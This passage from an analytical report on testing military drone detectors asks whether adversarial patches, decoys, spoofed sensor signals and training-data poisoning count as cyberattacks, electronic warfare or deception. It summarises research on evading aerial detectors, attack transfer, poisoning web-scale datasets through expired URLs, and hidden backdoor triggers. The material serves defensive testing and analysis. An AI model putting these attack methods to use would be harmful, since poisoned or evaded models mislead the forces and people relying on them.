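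Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that evasion is not a cyberattack, although the use of security headings might suggest that it is. The anti-hacking law uses language close to those headings, defining damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. They found no such damage when someone tricks a classifier, because the attacker has not deleted or corrupted anything. In the drone example, the classifier gives the wrong answer, but every number in w is intact and the image x is an accurate picture of a painted tank.

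So integrity can mean that nobody has tampered with the contents of a computer, or that the computer does its job properly even when an enemy tries to stop it. The painted pattern violates only the second kind of integrity. But that second meaning is very broad. An enemy who throws a net over a tank to hide it from the detector also violates it, and nobody would send a red team to test netting as a threat to integrity.

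Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of attacks on AI systems. They cover those that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying computers and platforms to traditional cybersecurity classifications.

### Bugs and statistical weaknesses

Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, compared weaknesses in AI with ordinary software vulnerabilities. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop held by research centres at Georgetown and Stanford. One of its authors was the chief of test and evaluation at the Pentagon's AI office, although he and the others did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. They found four differences, all of which apply to the drone:

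- The weakness comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the training procedure, so engineers may not be able to predict it before they train the detector.
- Retraining, the usual repair, can be expensive, and some weaknesses may have no repair at all.
- The weakness may be short-lived or local. A pattern that fools one version of the detector may not fool the next, or a version that another unit has adapted to its own terrain.
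- People often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The workshop's example was someone who wears sunglasses, which make face recognition harder but are hardly an attack.

As a result, Musser and colleagues expected organisations to keep running AI systems with known weaknesses and to limit the harm rather than remove the cause. Engineers also cannot prove that a detector is safe. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in common use.

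These differences count against putting evasion under cyber testing if cyber testing means finding bugs for programmers to fix, but that is a narrow definition. Musser and colleagues used a standard definition of a vulnerability as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. Those conditions can come from design decisions or changes in the environment as well as from defects. The kind of flaw matters more to who can repair the drone than to whether an enemy has attacked it.

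### How the catalogues treat model weaknesses

The Department of Defense's survivability manual requires cyber testers' tools to scan at least for the vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database, a public US government list of known vulnerabilities. The first exploited vulnerability in a machine-learning system to enter the database, in an entry numbered for 2019, was in Proofpoint's email filter. Siva Kumar and colleagues described how two researchers copied the model behind the filter, experimented on the copy until they found messages that it passed, and then got such messages through the real filter.

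The filter is a commercial product with many customers, who can all learn of a weakness from a public entry. The drone's detector is a military model trained on its own data, and its weaknesses would probably never appear in a public list. A scan could find an outdated software library on the drone but would not show that certain stripes hide a tank from the detector.

A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of weakness rather than faults in particular products. Since 2018 it has had an entry that fits the painted tank, now titled *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. One of its examples is altered road signs that mislead a driverless car. In the entry, MITRE attributes the weakness to poor training data and to inadequate testing and evaluation, much the same causes an effectiveness tester would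 look for. MITRE also tells analysts to review carefully before using the entry for a real vulnerability.

Analysts seem to use the entry rarely. On undated pages with the same title, CVELogic counts three recorded vulnerabilities under it, and GCVE lists a flaw that let remote attackers bypass the security policies of Cisco network products. That flaw is much closer to ordinary network security than to an attack on military machine learning in the field.

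In April 2026, MITRE added to its catalogue a list of the weaknesses that matter most for AI products, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. The list contains 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are general software weaknesses also found in products without AI. Of the four specific to AI, three concern generative AI and one covers adversarial inputs. MITRE acknowledges that it is "still difficult" to separate attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. The security profession includes attacks like the painted pattern in its field, but it has not worked out the details.

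### The effect on the mission

A missed tank has the same effect on the infantry company whether the enemy used paint or a stolen password. If attacks are judged only by their effect on the mission, all of these except extraction matter for effectiveness.

But this criterion cannot determine whether an attack is also a cyberattack. A hijacked radio link and a shell through the drone's wing can both make the mission fail, but testers put them in different categories. The criterion is best for deciding which attacks to include in the test plan. Even then, relying on it alone is risky, because a model stolen through extraction could lead to much better patterns a year later.

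### The case for calling these attacks cyber

The best argument for the cyber label is that an enemy may combine theft and evasion in one plan. He might steal the weights through a maintenance laptop, use them to calculate a pattern that fools the model, and paint it on his tanks. The Proofpoint researchers likewise copied the model before they evaded it. If cyber testers examine only the theft and a range crew examines only the paint, the cyber testers may record the theft as a minor leak, and the range crew may test a much weaker pattern than the enemy could design with the stolen weights.

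Cybersecurity also has procedures for recording, scoring and disclosing weaknesses. Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop thought these were probably broad enough to cover many AI weaknesses, and that the differences did not justify separate procedures. In its 2026 list, MITRE describes the weaknesses in its catalogue as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data, so the tank detector is not excluded merely because nobody wrote it by hand.

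This support is not all independent. Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, helped organise the workshop, and MITRE's list cites "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception", an article he wrote with Christine Lai.

The reply is that one cyber step does not make the whole plan a cyberattack. An enemy who hacks into a headquarters to locate a convoy and then shells the convoy has still used artillery, and testers would want an artillery expert. The workshop also dealt mainly with how organisations should manage weaknesses in their AI systems, which is a different job from testing a weapon against an enemy. Musser and colleagues themselves warned against giving the work to existing security teams without more training and resources, because it takes different technical skills. The argument strongly supports sharing information, since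 whoever paints the tank should know what the cyber testers managed to steal, but it does not show that the cyber testers should do the painting.

### The case against

Opponents of the label can point out that the enemy only changes the appearance of his own tank, as armies did long before computers, and never touches the drone's computer. If a painted pattern counts as a cyberattack, it is hard to say why netting, mud or parking under a tree does not. Calo and colleagues saw the same difficulty in law, where a court that punished someone for tricking a driverless car would struggle to explain why make-up that fools an airport camera was different.

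But many accepted cyberattacks do not begin with a break-in. In command injection, one of the general weaknesses on MITRE's list, the attacker types into a form that anyone may use, but words the entry so that the software runs part of it as a command. Calo and colleagues also cite a court that found a man had violated the anti-hacking law by sending thousands of emails to a single address, although anyone may send an email. If hostile input through an open channel can be a cyberattack, then the openness of the drone's camera does not rule out calling an attack through it a cyberattack.

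That reply works against anyone who insists on a break-in, but it does not solve the problem of netting. Command injection also gives the attacker some control over the computer, while the painted pattern only causes a wrong answer. One possible boundary is whether the attacker designed the object to exploit the model. A pattern calculated from w would then be an attack on the model, and a net that hides the tank from both people and machines would be camouflage. Testers could apply this rule to patterns they made themselves, but applying it to an enemy's tank would be much harder. Broad stripes might both exploit the model and hide the tank from people, and the intelligence report might not explain why the crew chose them.

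Under the Pentagon's definition, opponents of the cyberattack label have the better argument about evasion, because the action takes place outside cyberspace even though it has an effect inside a processor. Their argument is much weaker for poisoning, where the attacker usually alters stored data. A single answer for every attack on a model would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two.

### The argument among military testers

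Calo, Siva Kumar, Musser and their colleagues argued openly about the label, but mostly for civilian systems and often in terms of who might be liable. For military systems, the question is which testers should be responsible for the attack and which verdict a failure should count toward. The Pentagon's manuals settle parts of this by assigning tasks, but give no reasons for the assignments.

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to it. Smith and Martinez's team works at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, and published its method in a journal for professional testers. The team assesses a machine-learning component for cyber vulnerabilities in the software and data around the model, gaps in the model's performance, and vulnerabilities to adversarial machine learning.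 This is done alongside a full cyber assessment of the whole system.

An intruder could raise the drone's threshold t by editing a settings file, which Smith and colleagues would treat as a cyber vulnerability. Fog could lower the score f(x, w), which would be a performance gap. A painted pattern could also lower the score, which would be an adversarial vulnerability. The operator would see the same empty screen in all three cases, but each would need a different repair.

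Even this division leaves some overlap. Poisoning appears under adversarial machine learning, but tampering with the data that updates a model appears under cyber vulnerabilities. Smith and colleagues can tolerate the overlap because they give all three parts to one independent team, which must include experts in machine learning and in attacks on it. They propose how to organise the work but do not argue that either a cyber red team or an operational test agency should own it.

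## Are decoys, evasion patterns and false sensor signals cyberattacks, electronic warfare or ordinary deception?

Decoys, painted patterns and false signals all reach a model through its sensors. Decoys and patterns are forms of enemy deception and fit best in effectiveness testing, while most false signals belong to electromagnetic warfare. There is a case for cyber testing when the enemy breaks into a computer to prepare or deliver the attack, or sends a signal that the system executes as a command. The evidence is uneven, ranging from field experiments with printed patterns to second-hand stories.

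### Hiding from a model

The best-known story comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retold it for a military news site. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, the organisers challenged eight Marines to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

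Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, so it is one official's account of a single trial. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. A human sentry would probably have noticed the box, though, and the trial does show that people with no technical training and no access to the model's weights could find its blind spots within a day.

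The story of the Russian tyres has a different weakness. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres covering the wings and fuselages of bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. Some observers thought the tyres gave physical protection, while others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare the target's image with stored images. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at an event recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane.

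The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remark as confirmation of the second explanation. But the quoted words concern the effect on models. They do not establish why the Russians laid the tyres, and they include no detection rates. The War Zone also reported that Russia had painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, and its *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* described Black Sea Fleet ships with large areas painted black to break up their outlines in infrared. In both articles, The War Zone inferred the purpose from the appearance.

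Attempts to fool a missile that matches images against a library fall under the old category of countermeasures, whether or not the missile uses a learned model. A tester would put tyres on a parked aircraft and see whether the missile still finds it.

Replacing the human observer with a model changes what makes a good disguise. A decoy has to reproduce whatever features the model relies on, rather than look right to people. This can make deception easier, as it did for the Marines, or harder. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned that an inflatable F-35 would be worthless against advanced algorithms if it did not also imitate the real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity. Mistakes also spread more predictably, because two drones with the same weights will probably make the same mistake about the same tank, while two human sentries may disagree about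 what they see.

A test result may also go out of date faster. Moore worried that retraining a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings might take six months, and that the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted troops themselves to be able to label new images and have the model retrained. An operational test that includes tyres but not retraining would leave out how well the force adapts when the enemy changes the disguise.

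The Department of Defense's survivability manual groups decoys by their purpose, listing "deception (e.g., decoys, honeypots)" among the ways a US system can avoid attack. A honeypot is a fake computer set up to attract intruders, so the category covers deception both in the field and on networks. An enemy's inflatable tank that draws a US missile away from a real tank fits easily among the countermeasures that lethality testers have to consider.

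Decoys and camouflage should therefore stay in effectiveness testing. The best objection is that a range crew normally works from a planned list of countermeasures, and nobody would have put somersaults on it. The Department of Defense tells planners of cyber tests to give the team "freedom of exploration" so that it can discover things nobody predicted. The department also gives spectrum testers freedom to build realistic signal environments, but it has no matching instruction for tests of physical deception. This is a good reason to let an opposing force improvise on the range, but a poor reason to assign these tests to network specialists.

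### Printed patterns seen from the air

An evasion pattern is calculated to confuse a model, whereas tyres may do so by luck or trial and error. Most early demonstrations used cameras close to the ground. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), two earlier studies had designed patterns for aerial images but tested them only by adding them to image files. The 2021 team printed its patterns and placed them on car roofs and on the ground around the cars.

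*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the test closest to a military one. The team, mostly from RAND, a US policy research organisation, used a drone to film a Jeep driving among cabins, trees and clouds of dust in the Californian desert. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patterns in the scene. They ran the footage through four versions of a widely used object detector and called these physical attacks "entirely ineffective".

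*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), RAND's report for military readers, covers the same test and concludes that many attacks designed to hide objects are impractical in the field. When the team added patterns to image files, detection fell to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patterns sometimes caused a detector to identify one Jeep as two objects when the drone was at about 100 feet (30 metres), but the effect disappeared above that height. The report includes sample frames but no detection rates for the desert footage, so readers cannot tell from it how large the effect was at low altitude.

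Hartnett and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not search systematically through the possible conditions and that they judged some results by eye. They noted that none of their detectors was state of the art or optimised for the test conditions, although they had tuned one on drone images of a Humvee in the Californian desert. The test scene differed from the images used to train the detectors and design the patterns, which made the test harder for both. A military detector trained on images from the theatre where it would be used might do better against the patterns, but an enemy who had filmed his own tanks there could also design better patterns.

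Newer work is less reassuring for the drone's owners. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patterns against YOLOv3, an older detector that they had trained to find cars from above, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. They first added the patterns to images and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and locates cars while avoiding false reports.

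| Simulated test | No pattern | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, original images | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Around the car, original images | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On the roof, weather effects added | 34.2 | 16.5 | 7.1 |
| Around the car, weather effects added | 34.2 | 18.0 | 9.5 |

A random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's score by about 36 points, and a designed pattern lowered it by another 14. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the design, and the detector's average confidence supports this, falling by 73 per cent with the designed pattern and 29 per cent with the random one. But the score is closer to what an infantry company would notice, and most of its drop came from simply covering the roof. Simulated weather also lowered the score by 22 points with no enemy involved.

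The field results came from heights of about 40 metres and, using a drone, about 60 metres. The roof pattern was a sheet of paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. Woo and Lee reported a ratio, R, which is the detector's average confidence with the pattern divided by its average confidence without it. A lower R means a more effective pattern. Suppose the drone from the earlier example normally detects a tank with an average confidence of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. If R is 0.25, the average drops to about 0.23 and the drone will usually miss the tank, but if R is 0.75, the average is about 0.68 and the drone will usually report the tank.

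From 40 metres, R for the roof patterns was between 0.20 and 0.34, even when the cars were moving. Patterns on the ground around the car did worse, at 0.43 and 0.75, although they had reduced confidence the most in simulation. From 60 metres, the results for roof patterns included 0.21 in shade but 0.51 and 0.75 in direct sun. The abstract gives only the range of R from 40 metres, which makes the attack look more dependable than it was. Woo and Lee credit the table of field results to an earlier source, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

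These results don't necessarily contradict RAND's, since height matters only because it affects how much detail the camera captures. Suppose a video frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 metres of ground. Each metre spans 32 pixels, and a pattern 1.2 metres wide spans about 38. At twice the height, the pattern spans about 19 pixels and its details begin to merge, though a zoom lens would restore them. The drone is protected if it can recognise a tank in an image too coarse to show the pattern properly, so Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to train detectors on targets at the smallest possible scale.

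They also estimated that an enemy might need a pattern the size of a football field, but this was for surveillance from very long distances, and they used a sensor some 250 kilometres away as the comparison. The estimate does not apply to a small drone searching for tanks at two kilometres with a good lens. The camera angle is a better general argument for the defender, since a pattern on the roof may be nearly invisible from the side and the enemy can't choose where the drone flies.

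Another of RAND's arguments may understate how long a pattern could hide a vehicle from a drone. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a pattern worked 99 per cent of the time, a detector looking at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 times a second, or once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.

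Evasion patterns belong in effectiveness testing, alongside nets and decoys. Testers should compare them with random paint and ordinary netting, because a designed pattern is a new problem only to the extent that it works better than these cheap methods. Hartnett and colleagues made the same point about what would count as an interesting attack.

The best objection is that a range crew may paint a weak pattern, see the drone find the tank, and wrongly conclude that the model can withstand such patterns. A pattern's strength depends on what its designer knows about the model. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial car detectors, therefore considers two attackers. One designs a pattern without knowing about the defences, and the other has the trained model's parameters and knows how the defence works. A range test could use both kinds of pattern. The operational test agency might need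 a machine-learning specialist to design the second, but nobody would have to break into anything.

### How much the enemy has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the model, while in a black-box attack he has to build a substitute and hope that patterns that fool it will also fool the real model. When they do, researchers say the attack transfers. If attacks never transferred, the enemy would have to steal the model first, and cyber testers would have a strong case for being responsible for testing against all of these attacks.

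Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helped an attacker. They trained a simple model to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it got 73 per cent right. They then attacked it using different amounts of information. In the table, "architecture" means the model's general layout, without the weights.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
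|---|---|
| The exact weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10 per cent accuracy. The attacker who knew nothing specific about the model therefore did almost as much harm as the one who had stolen it. When the team blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different cameras, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

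The experiment probably overstates how well attacks transfer in war. The attacker could change every pixel, which no one can do to a tank in a field. The pictures were also so uniform, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged, that the substitute model may have ended up very similar to the original. In the desert, Hartnett and colleagues tested each printed pattern against models it wasn't designed for, but the patterns failed even against the models they were designed for, so the test gave no useful evidence about transfer.

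An enemy can attack the drone's detector without a cyber intrusion. He could train a substitute detector on his own pictures of his tanks, or simply experiment with tyres. Stealing the weights through an intrusion would save him work and some guesswork. Zhang and colleagues recommended protecting the weights and training data first, but noted that knowing the model's details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their experiment.

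The enemy must break into the system to change images after the camera has taken them. He might, for example, alter the drone's video on its way to a computer at headquarters, where a model analyses it. The result could be the same missed tank, but cyber testers should handle this case because he has manipulated data in transit. RAND's report left it out because it requires a cyberattack. RAND also doubted that an intruder would bother, since someone already inside the network could do much worse than adjust pixels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly found that, once an attacker has access to a system, ordinary cyberattacks on its AI are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs.

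Some people use "cyberattack" for attacks that involve no intrusion. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that "physical objects can be now used for cyberattacks", and its example is a few pieces of tape on a stop sign that make a self-driving car mistake it for a green light. This wording alerts security staff to a danger that no firewall will stop, but it also makes the tyres, the fir tree and the cardboard box count as cyberattacks.

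*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, described cyber access as the most likely route to harming an AI system and strong cyber defence as the first protection against it. But its committee warned that camouflage, concealment and deception can work even when cyber defences are strong, because an enemy can alter the scene without going through the traditional attack surface. The committee wanted testers to treat attacks on AI as one threat among many in realistic conditions. It also wanted red teams to look for new attacks, which implies that having range crews test against a fixed list would not be enough.

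### False navigation, radar and lidar signals

Electromagnetic warfare specialists have treated false signals as their responsibility for much longer than any field has claimed painted patterns. They claim false signals because the enemy attacks by transmitting energy, and their job is to find, imitate and resist hostile transmissions. Zhang and colleagues used the history of radar in the Second World War as a model for AI. Each side defeated the other's equipment, and the advantage went to whichever side noticed this first and replaced its equipment fastest.

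A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An enemy can transmit imitations with slightly different timing, and the receiver will calculate the wrong position. A drone that relies on such a receiver would have this weakness even if it used no machine learning.

This is electromagnetic warfare, because the transmitter meets the survivability manual's definition of electromagnetic attack. The manual's instructions for contested-spectrum tests also fit the case well. The Department of Defense has planners describe the enemy's techniques, the paths the enemy's signals could take, the system's protection, and how the system responds and recovers. Planners also have to account for safety. The manual gives the example of a jamming test that could disrupt navigation for nearby airliners, a problem few network testers have had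 to deal with.

The best objection is that the receiver is a computer and the false signal is false data. A security specialist could reasonably call this a loss of integrity, like editing the position in a file. That description of the harm is correct, but spectrum testers still have the skills needed to produce the signal safely and realistically. The objection is a better argument for having a cyber tester examine how the drone's software handles an impossible position, such as one that jumps three kilometres in a second.

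RAND looked at synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar returns along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. The images are hard for untrained people to read, so it is very tempting to give the job to a model. An enemy can deceive the radar passively, by placing metal corner reflectors near a vehicle to create bright spots in the image, or actively, by using a transmitter to insert false information.

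Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot wide. Their model scored 57 for mean average precision on ordinary images and 32 when each vehicle had a reflector at its centre. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no measurable effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56. The study combined the vehicles, backgrounds and reflectors on a computer, so this isn't a field result. The retraining also assumes that somebody has noticed the reflectors, although a cluster of bright spots in open country would be quite conspicuous.

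A reflector is best classed as a decoy or camouflage and tested for its effect on the mission, since the enemy sets out an object and transmits no signal of his own. One objection is that sending radar energy back to the receiver sounds like electromagnetic attack. The classification makes little practical difference, because the range crew can place the reflectors and a radar specialist can advise on where to put them.

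Transmitters that insert false radar returns are electromagnetic warfare. Zhang and colleagues noted that these returns can fool human analysts as well as models, because they exploit the way the radar forms an image. An enemy who can hide a convoy from both has no reason to design a signal that fools only the model. But a model might react to a much weaker or subtler false return than a person would. Spectrum testers who judge success by the analyst's screen would miss that reaction, so they should also record the model's output.

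Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The drone in the example doesn't carry lidar, but an uncrewed ground vehicle might use it to avoid obstacles. An enemy could send the sensor false pulses to make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. These pulses belong to electromagnetic warfare because the manual's spectrum covers every frequency, including laser light. The Department of Defense also lists a "laser surrogate" among the equipment that planners of spectrum tests may need. A sheet of reflective material might confuse the same vehicle without transmitting anything, which is the best objection to this classification, but the sheet would be an ordinary obstacle or decoy. The vehicle's operators would want to know about both the false pulses and the sheet.

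A trick that fools one sensor may not fool another. A printed pattern does nothing to a radar, and a radar reflector may make a vehicle easier to see on camera. Zhang and colleagues recommended combining sensors for this reason, but warned that combining them badly can make matters worse. They cited the Uber test car, equipped with a camera, radar and lidar, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times and discarded her previous track each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

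No enemy was involved in that accident, but an enemy might be able to cause something similar by making one sensor disagree with the others at the right moment. Testing each model on its own in a laboratory would not reveal this weakness. That requires testing the whole vehicle with its crew, which is another reason to assign these attacks to effectiveness testing, whoever operates the transmitter.

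### Models that listen to radio

Armed forces also use models to sort intercepted signals, for example to identify a type of radar or a speaker. An enemy can try to disguise its transmissions so that the model mislabels them. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested this only with voices and left out models that identify radars and other equipment, partly because public voice recordings were plentiful and let them keep the report unclassified.

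Their speaker-recognition model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time on average. A sophisticated attack that added almost inaudible noise lowered accuracy to 70 per cent. Turning down the volume lowered it to 75 per cent, adding static to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate to 32 per cent. Reducing the sampling rate by only a tenth seriously harmed accuracy, and human listeners did not notice the change.

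The comparison was lopsided, so it is weak evidence that crude methods beat sophisticated ones. The sophisticated method was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, but the team used it against software that recognises speakers. It fooled transcription software every time in digital tests but failed when the team played the recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, because the added noise drowned out the effect. Zhang and colleagues also described a newer attack from another group that succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests, though mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

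Disguising a transmission is much like painting a tank, in that the enemy alters something of his own and waits for the model to misread it. But the disguise still belongs mainly to electromagnetic warfare, which also includes protecting one's own forces from the other side's use of the spectrum, as the enemy does when he disguises a radio. The people who test receivers already have the transmitters, the frequencies and the permission to use them.

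The objection is stronger here than for satellite navigation, because the weakness is in the learned model. Spectrum testers often measure an attack by the strength of the jamming relative to the genuine signal, and a change that barely registers on that scale might still fool a classifier. They would need to add a measure such as the share of signals the model labels correctly, and someone on the team would need to understand how the model was trained.

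### Cyberattack "in and through" the spectrum

The survivability manual's table of attack surfaces complicates this division. Under the electromagnetic spectrum (EMS), the Department of Defense tells testers to look for weaknesses to "cyberspace attacks in and through the EMS". The manual does not explain the difference between "in" and "through".

"Through" is the easier word to interpret. An enemy could use a radio to get into a computer, for instance by taking over a drone's control link and sending commands that its software accepts as genuine, so that the drone turns for home. The radio only provides access, as a cable might, and this is a cyberattack by any of the usual criteria. "In" could refer to an attack on data while it travels over a radio link, or it could be a standard phrase that the drafters used to avoid leaving anything out.

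Either way, the phrase applies to "cyberspace attacks", which the manual defines as actions taken in cyberspace, so it does not make every false signal a cyberattack. A useful rule of thumb is to ask whether the system treats the signal as a measurement, such as a false navigation signal that gives a drone the wrong position, or as an instruction, such as a false control signal.

The rule is hard to apply in some cases. Navigation satellites, for example, also broadcast data that the receiver's software has to read, such as the date and details of their orbits. If an enemy sent an impossible date that crashed the receiver, the attack would exploit a programming error through a signal used for measurement. A cyber tester should look for that error, and would probably find it faster on a bench than a spectrum team would on a range.

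Cyberattacks and electronic warfare can't be separated by their effects, because the Department of Defense describes what both can do to a target with the same seven verbs: deny, degrade, disrupt, deceive, destroy, exploit and influence. The department also requires plans for cyber tests to explain how testers will find out whether the spectrum helps or hinders an intruder, and plans for spectrum tests to cover the use of electromagnetic operations to carry out or resist cyber exploitation.

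In a single test of the drone, a spectrum team could transmit a false position while a cyber red team tries to take over the control link. This could reveal problems that neither team would discover by testing alone. The operator might blame the intruder for the wrong position, or switch off the link to stop the intrusion and lose the only means of checking where the drone really is.

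## Is poisoning the training data a cyber problem or a performance problem?

Decoys and false signals affect the drone in flight, while poisoning affects its model during training or retraining. Poisoning is a cyber problem if an enemy breaks into the image store or corrupts a supplier, but not if he drives oddly marked lorries past the drone's camera for a year. The damage is to performance in every case, but an ordinary accuracy test catches only crude poisoning and will usually pass a model with a hidden trigger.

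### Break-ins, suppliers and public data

An intruder who reaches the image store can add, delete or relabel pictures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from the security firm Wiz reached customers' private files on SAP's AI platform and private models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It was the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that studied hidden triggers for several years. Tampering is easier for insiders, and the report cites press coverage of an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Cyber testers can look for such weaknesses with their usual methods, by checking who can change the images and whether anyone would notice.

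A supplier can do the same damage without breaking in. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026), several organisations jointly train a model to recognise targets in radar images, each using its own data, and the malicious ones add an artificial reflection to their images. This is a supply-chain problem. A buyer may never see those images, but testers can at least ask who collected and labelled them.

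Anyone with a little money can poison some public training data. Publishers of very large image collections often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noticed that some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. The team also found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy an article into its regular archive and vandalise it just beforehand. The archive would keep the false text even if a moderator removed it from the site minutes later.

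Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data, and they found no sign that anyone else had used expired addresses this way in the two collections they checked. Cyber testing is a reasonable place to cover this attack. Although buying an expired address isn't a break-in, the attacker changes data on a network, and the remedy is an ordinary security tool. The publisher lists a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each file, so that users can detect a swapped picture. A hash cannot show that the picture was free of tampering when the publisher first listed it.

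### An enemy who poses for the camera

An enemy can poison training data without breaking into a computer or falsifying a label. Suppose the drones patrol a border for a year and the engineers retrain the model on what they record. The enemy paints white triangles on hundreds of lorries and drives them where the drones can see them. Labellers correctly mark each one as a lorry. The model may learn to treat the triangle as a sign of a lorry, and on the first day of the war the enemy paints triangles on his tanks.

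"Cyber" does not describe this attack well, because the Pentagon's definition requires the enemy to act in cyberspace, and this enemy acted on a road. The engineers put the images into the computer themselves. Access controls don't help, because the drone is supposed to record whatever drives past. It would be more useful for someone who knows the enemy's vehicles to look through the images and ask why so many lorries have triangles on them.

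The National Academies committee extended its warning about camouflage and deception to training data and even labels. It wanted red teams to study an enemy who influences training without compromising any network.

The experimental evidence is thin. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes the closest case, an attack on a model that identifies how a radio signal carries its information. Instead of altering stored data, the attacker distorts some signals before transmission by driving the transmitter's amplifier past its limit, and the receiver records the distortion as part of the signal. Salmi and Bogucka argue that this avoids both the security monitoring around a stored dataset and the clean backup that defenders might restore. In a simulation with 10,000 short stretches of signal, distorting 5 per cent of them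 gave the attacker a success rate of about 95 per cent. But the attacker also changes the labels on those signals, which would normally require access to the dataset. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a physical trigger can survive transmission and recording, but it does not show that an enemy could carry out the whole attack without that access.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) provides indirect support. The researchers took public radar images of tanks and other military vehicles and altered the backgrounds so that each type of vehicle tended to appear against its own pattern. A model trained on these images scored 99.86 per cent on test images with the same alteration and 82.18 per cent on the originals, so it had relied heavily on the background. The researchers made these changes digitally, but an enemy might produce a similar effect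 by always parking one type of vehicle on the same kind of ground.

Training data can also be poisoned by accident. Reese and colleagues describe models that associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows include grass, and they call such weaknesses "natural" trojans. The Pentagon requires test plans to allow for "inadvertent or malicious" poisoning, which makes sense because testers may be unable to tell which kind they have found.

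Frequent retraining gives the enemy more chances to poison the training data. Central Command's Schuyler Moore wanted quick updates so that models could keep up with new disguises, but those updates would also train the models on more pictures of whatever the enemy chose to display. The National Academies committee called this an inherent trade-off. The Department of Defense's AI manual requires the program manager to have a strategy for preventing field data from harming the model's behaviour. Test plans must also state when and how often engineers retrain the model, including during tests.

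### How a hidden trigger gets through an accuracy test

The mechanism is easier to follow with false labels. Suppose the engineers have 5,000 pictures of tanks and 5,000 of lorries, and an attacker adds 100 pictures of tanks with white triangles, all labelled as lorries.

1. Early in training, the model gives the 100 pictures high scores, because they look like tanks. The training procedure counts these scores as errors.
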